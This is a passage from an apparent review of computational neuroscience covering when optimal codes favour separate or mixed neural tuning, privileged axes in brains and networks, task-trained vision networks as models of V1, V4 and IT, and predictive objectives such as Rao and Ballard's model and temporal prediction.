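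In another dataset, the pairs are spread evenly over the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, so the variance is 1/6 in every direction. Separate units still need offsets of 1, so their total cost is 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3. The mixed signals only go down to −1/√2, so mixed units need offsets of only 1/√2, and their total cost is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3.

| Data | Separate tuning | 45-degree mixing |
|---|---|---|
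| Square | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| Diamond | 7/3 | 4/3 |

The objective, the penalty and the number of units are the same in both cases, so the difference in the best tuning comes entirely from the data. In the square, s₁ and s₂ can reach their lowest values together, and a unit that adds them needs a large offset for that case. In the diamond, one is always zero when the other is at its lowest, so such a unit needs only a small offset. Correlation doesn't explain the difference, because s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated in both datasets.

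The preference for separate tuning is also sharp. For the square, rotating by an angle θ away from it raises the total to 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|, so even five degrees of mixing adds 13%. If negative firing were allowed, there would be no offsets, and the total would be 2/3 at every angle.

### From independence to range

The general version of the square example is due to Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They consider any number of independent factors, each with a mean of zero and a range from −a to a, and units that respond linearly to them. If C is the population's total variance and M_jk is the weight of factor k in unit j, the smallest possible mean squared activity is

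(1 + a²/variance of a factor) × C + a² Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

where the sum runs over all units j and all pairs of different factors k and l, with each pair counted in both orders. The first part is the same for all codes with the same total variance. The second is zero only if each unit responds to at most one factor, so separate tuning is always cheapest. For the square, the first part is 8/3, and 45-degree mixing adds 2.

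Whittington and colleagues also published a theorem that fixed the size of the readout weights instead of the total variance. In October 2026 they corrected it, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. The theorem holds only if the units respond linearly to the factors. Their counterexample uses the same square. Four units share the sum and the difference of s₁ and s₂, with one unit for the positive values of each and another for the negative values. None of them needs an offset. The total is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same overall size. (The two-unit code above costs 8/3 because its squared weights add up to 2, where these add up to 4.)

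In the counterexample, the four-unit code has a cost of 2/3 at any angle of rotation, including zero, so separate and mixed tuning are equally good. Non-negative firing no longer favours separate tuning, because splitting each signal between two units avoids the offsets that raised the cost of mixing. The result that each neuron should handle one factor therefore also depends on the architecture. For nonlinear networks, Whittington and colleagues rely on simulations, in which separate tuning often appeared.

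Within linear codes, independence turns out to be more than is needed. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived the exact condition for any finite dataset. For two quantities measured from their means, with signs chosen so that neither falls further below its mean than it rises above it, separate tuning is best if every mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ satisfies

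(lowest value of the mixture)² + 2w₁w₂ × (mean of s₁s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

With both weights at 1, an equal mixture gives 4 on the left side and 2 on the right for the square, so separate tuning is better. For the diamond, the left side is 1 and the right side is still 2, so mixing is better.

Geometrically, separate tuning is best if the smallest convex shape around the data contains the ellipse defined by the quantities' lowest values and their correlation. In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. If we cut equal triangles off the corners of the square, separate tuning remains best until the shape is a regular octagon, which touches the circle on every side. The octagon has 17% less area than the square, and its two quantities are clearly dependent, since a very low s₁ rules out a very low s₂.

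Taken literally, the theorem makes the best code depend heavily on rare events. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed, because the theorem requires perfect reconstruction of every point, however improbable. When they allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare points. The best code also depends on the directions in which the quantities enter the network. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington show that if two quantities affect the inputs in similar ways, a penalty on weights pushes their codes together. This can produce mixed tuning in data that would otherwise favour separate tuning. It can also cancel the effect of range and produce separate tuning in data that would otherwise favour mixing.

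To test whether range matters in nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues used images with a single lit pixel. They trained networks to output the region containing the pixel and the pixel's position within that region, each numbered from one to nine. Each hidden unit specialised in one of the two outputs when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised, but not without these constraints. Removing combinations at the corners, where both numbers were extreme, produced units that mixed the two outputs. Removing those along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically. For the same degree of dependence between the two numbers, correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners did.

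The theory may also explain a disagreement between two experiments on the entorhinal cortex, a brain region in which grid cells fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. Boccara and colleagues found that the firing locations shifted towards rewards, so the cells' activity reflected both space and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid but the cells still encoded only space. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed throughout a day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's team alternated fixed rewards with randomly scattered ones, so every combination was possible, although reward and position were still correlated.

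Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, trained to output its position and its displacement from a reward. They varied the proportion of simulated rooms in which the rewards were fixed. Separate units represented space and reward until the rewards were fixed in every room, when units came to represent both. The model fits the experiments well, but the theorists knew the results in advance. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Whittington and colleagues note that the animals whose grids shifted ran the same routes repeatedly. A stronger test would vary only the range of combinations of space and reward, in the same animals.

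Some mixed tuning may be a product of the analysis. In another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit coded for one object. When the researchers analysed the units using only two of the objects, units that coded for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. An experimenter who has overlooked a variable could likewise mistake units that code for it for units with mixed tuning.

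### When the best code determines every unit

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington ask whether all optimal populations must contain the same tuning curves, which is a more general question than whether units separate particular quantities. They first rewrite the problem in terms of representational similarity instead of the activities themselves. For many objectives and costs the rewritten problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. If only one pattern of similarities is optimal, all optimal populations of a given size are rotations of one another, and the remaining question is which rotations keep every firing rate non-negative.

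We can plot two units' responses to each stimulus as a point, with one unit's rate along each axis. If each unit is sometimes silent while the other is active, there are points on both axes, and any rotation that does more than swap the units makes some of the rates negative. But if the two tuning curves overlap so much that neither unit is ever more than twice as active as the other, the points lie in a wedge that starts about 27 degrees from each axis. We can then rotate the points by up to about 27 degrees either way, and the new tuning curves are just as good as the old ones.

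For larger populations, the theorem requires the tuning curves to be "different enough". The test uses ellipses that are centred on the population's mean response and just reach zero activity for each unit. If the smallest convex shape around the responses contains at least one of these ellipses, and a technical condition on where they touch holds, the only permissible rotations swap units. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington illustrate this with two model place cells, neurons that fire at one location. The tuning is unique when the two locations are far enough apart, but when they overlap too much, a rotation yields two quite different curves with the same similarities.

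A weaker result covers populations in which some units fail this test. If two groups of units code for variables that can take any combination of values, no optimal code mixes the groups, even if the units within a group can be rotated among themselves. An experimenter could then trust the separation between groups but not the exact tuning curve of each neuron.

The "different enough" condition is sufficient for unique tuning but is only conjectured to be necessary. The theorem also assumes more units than data points, although this can be relaxed if the best solution needs only a few units. Checking conditions of this kind is often computationally intractable for large populations. The theorem also applies only where there is a single best pattern of similarities, which isn't always so. In the four-unit code for the square, the responses to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity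 of 0 without mixing and 0.5 with 45-degree mixing, yet both versions have the same cost.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington regard their result as a partial defence of studying single neurons. The defence assumes that the brain is at, or very near, the optimum of a problem that theorists have specified correctly. If the objective or the costs are wrong, the theorem may still guarantee unique tuning curves, but they will be the solution to a different problem.

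### ON and OFF units

The same framework explains why some variables have two types of unit and others only one. In the retina, ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. Splitting the signal lets both types stay near zero much of the time, whereas a single unit would need an offset to signal both. Many variables in the brain are not split this way. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin conjectured that whether a variable is split depends on how often it is zero.

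Dorrell, Latham and Whittington confirmed this for a non-negative variable I that a linear readout must recover, with a price on squared activity and on weights. Here the units' responses can be nonlinear. A single channel is best when

probability that I = 0 > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

If I is zero with probability q and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the right-hand side is (1 − q)/2, so a single channel is best when I is zero more than a third of the time. A single ON channel is silent at zero, which keeps average activity low when zeros are this common. If zeros are less common, average activity is lower when the silent point is at some intermediate value and an OFF unit signals anything below it.

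Sparse variables should therefore be encoded by a single channel and dense variables by a pair of channels. This fits the contrast between dense codes in the retina and sparse codes in the cortex. As with the square and the diamond, the kind of tuning changes while the objective and the costs stay the same. The threshold applies to a single variable that is reconstructed exactly, so it supports the general idea better than it supports any prediction about a particular cell type.

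### Preferred axes in brains and networks

These theories imply that the axes defined by single units should often be special, in that rotating the population's responses would lose some advantage. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether this is true of real systems. They compared two systems' responses to the same stimuli. For each unit in one system, they found the most correlated unit in the other, then measured the pair's correlation on new stimuli. They repeated this after rotating one population at random. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the correlation on average.

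Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the original axes of sensory cortex, and of networks for vision and hearing, matched across systems reliably better than rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later reported a similar result for 12 language models. The average correlation between units in different models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction in all 12 comparisons.

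de Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading sentences. Random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The brain measurements came from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons, so they say little about the tuning of single neurons. In all these comparisons, the best possible rotation of a model's axes gave a closer match than the original axes did. The authors therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

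The rotation test detects that something favours the units' own axes, but it doesn't identify the cause. Non-negative activity is one candidate, and in language models the optimiser may contribute. The objective alone is an unlikely explanation, because an objective that depends only on the output is unaffected by rotation when the readout can compensate. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks develop selective units too, which counts against the idea that brains have units for faces and food because these matter to people. It proposes that preferred axes improve performance under structural constraints, such as a nonlinear response in each unit. To test this, the researchers trained networks to classify small photographs, with an extra term in the loss that either raised or lowered the alignment of their axes with those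 of a reference network.

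## What task training adds to architecture and input in vision networks

Nobody can calculate the best tuning curve for recognising a chair in a cluttered photograph, so for tasks like this researchers train networks and compare the networks' units with recorded neurons. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond mainly to faces or other kinds of object.

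### Fitting network units to neurons

The standard experiment takes networks that differ in one factor, such as the task, the architecture or the training images, and asks which of them best predicts a set of neurons. The experimenters show the same photographs to an animal and to each network. For each neuron, they use regression to find the weighted sum of the network's units that comes closest to the neuron's responses:

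predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the units in one layer, and b and the weights w are specific to that neuron. They choose the weights using some of the photographs and test the predictions on others. The score, called explained variance, is the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the share of the neuron's variance that repeats when the animal sees the same photograph again. If the squared correlation is 0.3 and 60% of the variance is repeatable, the network explains half of what any model could.

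A high score shows that a weighted sum of the network's units can extract the information that drives the neuron, but not that any unit shares the neuron's tuning. Suppose a neuron responds only to faces, while one network unit responds equally to faces and cars and another only to cars. Subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's predicts the neuron perfectly, though neither unit is selective for faces. Rotating the network's population also leaves the score of an ordinary regression unchanged, because the regression can recombine the units.

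Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in voxels. Many compare representational similarity instead of fitting a regression. Because this method has no fitted weights to rescale the network's features, the result also depends on how strongly the network represents each one.

### Recognition performance and the inferior temporal cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) established the approach for this research in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images of animals, boats, chairs, faces and other objects. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

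The researchers then tested thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Each network's design depended on 57 parameters, including the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. One search drew 2,016 designs at random, and another selected designs for accuracy at categorising objects. Accuracy correlated with fit to IT at 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those from the second search. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as networks from a third search, which selected designs directly for their fit to IT.

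Yamins and colleagues next built a four-layer network whose top layer matched the recorded IT sites in supporting object recognition. This layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model they tested. The third layer best matched V4, at 51.7%, compared with 33% for the top layer. Since the search for this network had used no neural data, they inferred that the need to recognise objects also shapes earlier stages of visual processing.

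Accuracy alone would not have produced this fit. Yamins and colleagues considered a hypothetical observer that knows the category of every image, and it explained only 15% of the variance in IT responses. They concluded that the layered architecture and optimisation for task performance work together, and that neither is sufficient.

The networks in the first searches had random filter weights. The searches adjusted the networks' design and the range from which the weights were drawn, and only a simple classifier on top learned from labelled images. This process is closer to natural selection acting on innate wiring than to learning, and most researchers would now call such networks untrained. The experiment varied how well networks did one task but tried no others, so it couldn't show whether a different goal would have picked out equally good networks.

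### Changing only the task

Taskonomy, a computer vision project, later made that comparison possible by publishing networks for more than 20 tasks, such as marking edges, estimating depth and naming the type of scene, along with about 4.5 million images labelled for every task. All the networks learned from the same images and have the same encoder architecture, the layers that turn an image into a compact description. Only the labels and the decoder, which turns the description into an answer, depend on the task.

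Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, used 23 of these encoders and an untrained one to predict the responses of 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4. For each encoder, they chose the layer and image scale that gave the best predictions. In V4, the encoders trained to classify scenes and objects predicted responses best, with correlations of 0.412 and 0.409 between predicted and actual responses. Two encoders trained to detect edges or distinctive points in the 2D image did no better than the untrained one.

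The leading tasks in V1 had little in common. Labelling every pixel with a category, estimating depth and dividing the image into regions all gave correlations of about 0.69. Cadena and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups and, for each group, measured how much of the gap between the untrained encoder and the best group it closed. Every group closed more than 74% of the gap in V1, but the group of two-dimensional tasks closed only 16% of it in V4.

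The advantage of classification in V4 is real but modest. Three tasks that concern solid shape closed 81% of the gap between the untrained encoder and the scene classifier. Even the best of the 23 explained only 12.5% of the explainable variance in V4, against 49.6% in V1, so most of what these V4 neurons do remains unexplained. (The much higher figure from Yamins and colleagues comes from different images and from electrodes that each picked up several neurons.)

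When Cadena and colleagues also combined the object and scene classification encoders, the V4 correlation rose to 0.432. Adding a third task improved it by only 0.4% on average. They argue that the sensitivity to shape and depth that physiologists have found in V4 could therefore result from classification goals. If so, tuning to a property such as depth doesn't imply an objective that involves estimating it.

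The training images also made a difference. Every tested network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, predicted V4 better than the best Taskonomy encoder. But the monkeys had also viewed ImageNet photographs, which may have favoured those networks.

In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2020) compared 18 Taskonomy encoders with fMRI from 16 people viewing indoor scenes. Of two brain regions that respond especially to scenes, the occipital place area was most similar to encoders trained on three-dimensional tasks, and the parahippocampal place area to encoders trained on semantic tasks, such as scene classification. The three best encoders together explained more than 60% of the explainable variance in nine of the 15 visual cortex regions they mapped. Many regions resembled encoders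 for several tasks, and the researchers suggest that such a region may perform some function not covered by the tasks they tested.

Dwivedi and colleagues also found that early visual cortex was most similar to the encoder trained to detect edges, which seems to contradict the finding that the task hardly matters in V1. The choice of layers probably explains this. Dwivedi and colleagues used only the last two layers of each encoder, where a scene classifier may already have discarded much of the detail about edges. Cadena and colleagues could use early layers, where all the trained encoders had features suited to V1, and encoders trained on several two-dimensional tasks kept these features in their later layers. The task may therefore affect how far V1-like features persist through a network more than whether they develop.

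### Separate units for faces and objects

These scores don't show whether single units specialise. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. Networks trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. The researchers then trained one network on both tasks, without building in any division between them. Silencing the units that contributed most to one task harmed that task much more than the other. The separation was clearer in later layers. Other categories also separated, to varying degrees.

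Dobs and colleagues argue that the brain has dedicated face regions for the same reason that their network separated faces from objects, which is that separate machinery is the best way to recognise both. But the network's two tasks used different photographs as well as different labels, so the data may have contributed to the separation.

In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) used the same approach to ask why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They trained networks on various combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects, then compared the networks with magnetic recordings of people's brain activity. Networks whose training included object categorisation represented the illusory faces in a more brain-like way.

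In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) defend this kind of inference in general. Neuroscientists usually ask how the brain does something, because they have had no good way to ask why it works that way. Now they can optimise a network for a task that people perform and see whether it acquires a behavioural or neural property found in people. If it does, optimisation for the task is a candidate explanation of why people have that property.

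Showing that an objective caused a property requires a comparison with networks that weren't trained on that objective. Object-trained networks, which fail at faces, provide one such comparison. If untrained networks also have the property, the objective is a much weaker explanation for why people have it.

### Selective units without training

Some selectivity appears without training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and showed it faces and 15 other classes of image. They found face-selective units in its last convolutional layer.

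Part of the reason may be that photographs of faces resemble one another, so a unit that happens to respond strongly to one face will tend to respond to others, even if its weights are random. Convolution also suits natural images. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), the full paper on this work, points out that a random convolutional network can restore a damaged picture without training, which implies that its architecture already reflects some low-level statistics of such images.

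*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reviews similar findings for number. Researchers found units tuned to the number of items in an image, first in a network trained only to recognise objects and later in networks with random weights. A unit can get this tuning by adding inputs that increase with number to inputs that decrease. For example, if one input rises until there are five dots and then levels off, while another stays level up to five dots and then falls, their sum is greatest at five.

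A unit's preference for faces or numbers is therefore weak evidence that the system was optimised for a task involving them. The division of labour that Dobs and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because it concerns which units each of two learned skills depends on.

Untrained networks can also predict neural responses well by regression. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared dozens of wide, randomly weighted networks with recordings from monkeys and people. In the best ones, successive layers represented the image at fewer positions but with many more features at each. These convolutional networks came close to classic pretrained ones, according to the ScienceBlog news article *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* (2025). Extra features helped other architectures much less, so convolution appears to do more than give the regression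 more features to combine.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find network architectures that resemble the brain. Even with random weights, the resulting networks matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did, as measured by both regression and representational similarity. This shows how closely architecture alone can match the brain, but it is weaker evidence of why brains respond as they do, because the search selected architectures for that match.

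### What training adds

Against these results, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured what training adds to nine architectures with between 8 and 201 layers. They compared an untrained and an ImageNet-trained version of each network with fMRI responses in human IT, recorded from 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They made each comparison with and without reweighting the features within each layer to fit the brain data, and tested the reweighted networks on new images and new people. On average, the networks accounted for the following shares of explainable variance:

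| | Features as they are | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | about 20% | 48% |

Training and reweighting each help somewhat, but together they help far more than the sum of their separate effects. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives a network many of the features that matter in IT, but in the wrong proportions. The wrong proportions are understandable, since ImageNet has no category for faces or people, and humans use vision for much more than naming objects.

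*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) places the emphasis the other way. It compared two versions of AlexNet with IT and found that architecture contributed more than learned weights. The table may also help to explain this contrast, because Truzzi and Cusack used each layer's features as they were, and training makes the smaller difference to such features in the results of Storrs and colleagues.

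Reweighting also removed most of the differences between architectures. After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than individual people did. Storrs and colleagues therefore think the networks' shared structure, a deep series of local filters whose receptive fields grow from layer to layer, matters more than their individual designs.

### Training images and the limits of the score

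*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison to tasks and training images. It covered 224 models, grouped so that one factor varied while others stayed the same. Convolutional networks and transformers, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, predicted responses in high-level human visual cortex almost equally well. Networks trained with very different objectives, such as matching different views of the same image or matching images to captions, also performed almost equally well. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect on these predictions.

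This doesn't quite contradict the V4 results. Matching views and matching captions both require a network to distinguish the contents of images, whereas local detail can be enough for the tasks that did worst in V4. Konkle and Alvarez, in *Beyond category-supervision*, likewise found that a network could predict human responses to objects after learning only to tell individual images apart, with no category labels. It may be most useful to compare broad families of tasks, with the exact loss mattering little within each family.

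The measure may also hide differences between models. Conwell and colleagues report that many models tied in their scores even though their internal representations clearly differed, and suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. A regression can weight the useful features of any sufficiently rich network heavily and nearly ignore the rest.

Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation of these ties in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of activity across units, in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions most similar to the human brain were those that nearly all the networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions barely changed its representational similarity to the brain. A score that depends mainly on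 what all trained networks share is therefore weak evidence about how a particular task affects particular units.

Representational similarity is also biased towards the features that networks represent most strongly. *Representation Biases* (2026) reports that networks represent some features, such as simple or common ones, more strongly than their importance for the task warrants. Two networks could look alike because the same simple features dominate both, even if they differ in weaker features that may matter just as much for the task.

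One stricter test is whether a network matched to one brain region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. These patterns are very stable from person to person. Networks that score high on the usual measures often fail to reproduce them, and networks with equal scores on those measures can differ sharply on this test.

### Whether better recognition still means a better fit

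The link that Yamins and colleagues found between accuracy and fit has weakened as networks have improved. Storrs and colleagues tested nine networks with ImageNet error rates from 4.9% to 20.9%, and the more accurate ones did not match IT significantly better. Nine networks are too few to detect a weak trend, but much larger comparisons show the same plateau. Across more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions, larger networks continued to become more like people in their recognition behaviour, while their fit to neurons levelled off. This happened with every architecture and training set tested, although higher visual areas benefited more from scale than lower ones.

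The trend that Yamins and Nayebi report, in which networks that do better on their tasks generally predict neurons better, may therefore come largely from the weaker networks. In early comparisons, the more accurate networks were those that could cope with changes in position and pose, as IT can. Modern networks can all largely do this, and further gains in accuracy may come from distinctions that matter for ImageNet but not for a monkey. Optimising these networks harder for the same objective doesn't seem to give them the properties of IT that they still lack.

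### Early, middle and high-level areas

How much the task matters depends on the visual area. In V1 the choice of task makes little difference, so a neuron's preference for an edge reveals almost nothing about which visual task the system serves. Researchers disagree about whether a network needs training at all to predict V1 responses. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* (2025) reports that networks with random weights can predict early areas well if they are complex enough, but not later areas. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, found untrained networks as good as trained ones at V1, using fMRI from three people who viewed 720 images. However, Cadena and colleagues and Storrs and colleagues found that training improved the prediction of V1. The untrained networks in these studies differed in size and design, and a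 sufficiently complex random network may provide features that a simpler one has to learn.

Changing only the training task has affected predictions of single neurons most clearly in V4. Encoders trained to classify objects or scenes predict V4 neurons better than encoders trained on edges or other local features, and some of the latter do no better than an untrained encoder. The evidence favours tasks that depend on the content of an image, but it does not favour object classification over the others.

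Training matters more in IT and its human counterpart than in V1, but most successful tasks give similar scores, and the match is incomplete. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, tested 14 convolutional networks and found that some fully captured how lower visual areas represent real objects, but none did so for higher areas, regardless of training.

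More specific changes to the task can still matter at this level. People's brains tend to group an animal-shaped mug with animals, whereas standard networks group it with objects. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) compared a standard ImageNet network with two others, one that had learned to group such things with animals and one that had learned to group them with objects. In the front part of the human ventral temporal cortex, which includes high-level object areas, the animal-grouping network's representational similarity correlated with the brain's at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the object-grouping network and 0.08 for the standard one. The animal-grouping network had no such advantage further back in the same cortex.

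## Prediction as the proposed objective

The networks that best predict the responses of V4 neurons learned from photographs that people had labelled. Animals get few labels, but they continually see what happens next, so a brain could learn to predict its future input without labels. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* gives two reasons why this might be useful: a good model of the world should predict well, and predictive features help to guide action.

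### What "the brain predicts" can mean

This phrase can stand for three separate claims.

- Prediction is an objective: evolution or learning adjusted the brain's connections to reduce errors in predicting later input.
- Prediction is a computation: some units signal what to expect, and others signal the difference between this expectation and what arrives.
- Neural activity contains predictive information: someone who recorded it could forecast later input better than chance.

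Finding predictive information in a system's units doesn't show that the system was trained for prediction, although successful training for prediction does leave such information there. A thermometer reading carries information about the temperature an hour later because temperature changes slowly, but the thermometer doesn't compute a forecast and nobody designed it to provide one. An engineer could also wire a circuit by hand to subtract predictions from inputs, without optimising anything. Conversely, a network optimised for prediction may process its input in a single pass, with no unit that signals an error.

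"Predictive coding" usually refers to a computation, although it is also the name of a learning algorithm. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues describe the standard version of the computation, in which each brain area receives predictions from the area above, compares them with its own input and sends the error upwards. They wrote the review for OpenScope, an Allen Institute programme that runs experiments proposed by outside scientists.

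### Rao and Ballard's account of end-stopping

The best-known model of this type, published by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard in 1999, explains why some V1 neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the receptive field. This effect, called end-stopping, is a form of surround suppression, in which stimuli around the receptive field reduce a neuron's response.

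Rao and Ballard's network had two levels. The lower level's activities r, multiplied by weights U, predicted a patch of a natural image, and the higher level predicted r itself. If r̂ is the higher level's prediction, the network minimised

|image − U r|² / σ₁² + |r − r̂|² / σ₂² + costs on activities and weights

where σ₁ and σ₂ set how much each kind of error counts. The activities adjusted quickly to each image and the weights slowly over many images. After training, the units that signalled the difference between r and r̂ were end-stopped.

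A simplified example shows why. Suppose three neighbouring units each detect one part of a line, and the higher level can predict only one pattern, in which all three are equally active. A long line produces the activities (1, 1, 1), which the higher level predicts perfectly, so the error is zero. A short line produces (0, 1, 0). The higher level's best prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which leaves an error of 2/3 for the middle unit. The middle error unit therefore responds to the short line but not to the long one. Without the prediction, its response to both lines would be 1. Edges in natural images usually continue for some distance, so the trained network learned to predict long lines. Disabling the feedback that carried these predictions removed most of the end-stopping.

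Rao and Ballard used still images, so "prediction" here means estimating the present input from a more abstract description of it. Their objective is hierarchical and related to sparse coding. If the model is right about V1, it supports the view that V1 computes this kind of prediction, but it does not show that V1 was optimised to predict the future.

Physiologists have found that suppressing feedback from higher visual areas reduces surround suppression in V1, as the model implies. But other networks show the same effect without error units. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model*, Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026) trained a network with three groups of units on films of natural scenes. The first group predicted the next frame, and each higher group predicted the next activity of the group below. The groups exchanged their activity, not their errors. Feedback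 reduced the first group's response to the largest gratings by 25%, compared with 34% in mouse V1 and 52% in macaque V1.

Klavinskis-Whiting and his co-authors also trained an autoencoder with the same hierarchy, which reproduces its input instead of predicting what comes next. It showed even more surround suppression than the predictive network, but removing its feedback made its responses much weaker. Surround suppression alone therefore doesn't favour a predictive objective, but how it changes when feedback is removed is more informative.

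### Predicting the next moment

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018) tested prediction as an objective in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*. Their theory, temporal prediction, is that sensory neurons represent the features of the recent past that best predict the immediate future. Unlike predictive coding, in which the goal is a compact description of the whole input, temporal prediction involves discarding information that doesn't help predict what comes next.

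The network had one layer of hidden units. For vision, it received seven frames of film, covering 280 milliseconds, and predicted the next 40 milliseconds. For hearing, it received 200 milliseconds of natural sound and predicted the next 15. A penalty on the size of the weights favoured sparse connections. The visual units became selective for oriented edges, like neurons in V1, and the auditory units became selective for frequency bands, like neurons in the primary auditory cortex.

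Sparse coding can also produce edge detectors, so the timing of the responses is more useful for telling the two objectives apart. Real neurons in both areas weight very recent input most heavily, and in the auditory cortex, brief excitation typically precedes a longer period of inhibition. The predictive units had this asymmetry. A sparse coding model trained on the same films and sounds did not, because it gave every moment in its time window equal importance. This favours prediction over sparse coding, but the models also differed in other ways. For example, the predictive model had a penalty on its weights, while the sparse coding model had a penalty on its activity.

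Singer and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units and the strength of the penalty. Across 55 combinations, the networks that predicted sounds best also had tuning most like that of neurons recorded in ferrets (r² = 0.8). For sparse coding, better reconstruction was not associated with more realistic tuning. However, the right penalty strength might improve both prediction and tuning without one causing the other. The objective was also not enough by itself to explain the tuning, since networks with linear hidden units predicted less well and had less realistic tuning.

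*Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to changing only the objective. It stacked four such networks, each trained to predict the next activity of the one below. Units in the first network responded to spots, like neurons in the retina. Higher networks contained units like V1's simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular position, and complex cells, which respond to an edge across a range of positions. In the top network, three of the 37 direction-selective units responded to the overall motion of a pattern rather than the motion of its component stripes, as some neurons in the middle temporal area do.

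The same architecture, trained on the same films to estimate the present frame, produced only about 2% as many simple cells as the network trained to predict the next frame, and no complex cells. Training for prediction on films with the frames in random order produced about 4% as many simple cells and 13% as many complex cells. Both the objective and the temporal structure of the data therefore mattered. But the control network's input included the frame it had to estimate, so it needed little information from the earlier frames, and its first-stack units made little use of them. The result shows that predicting the next frame produces more realistic tuning than copying the present one, but other objectives that require combining information over time might do as well.

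PredNet, a network built by William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox, has a predictive objective, since it learns to predict the next frame of a film, and a predictive computation, since each layer passes its errors to the next. In 2020 its designers reported that its units showed surround suppression and responded less to expected images. Singer and colleagues compared it with their own network, whose layers pass features forward instead of errors. PredNet predicted the responses of 166 V1 neurons to still images slightly better than their network did, but it did worse on 23 recordings of responses to films.

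The same comparison included VGG, a network trained to label still photographs. It predicted V1 responses to still images slightly better than the temporal prediction model did, and the two models did not differ significantly for films. Accurate prediction of V1 responses is therefore weak evidence for a predictive objective, even when the stimuli are films.

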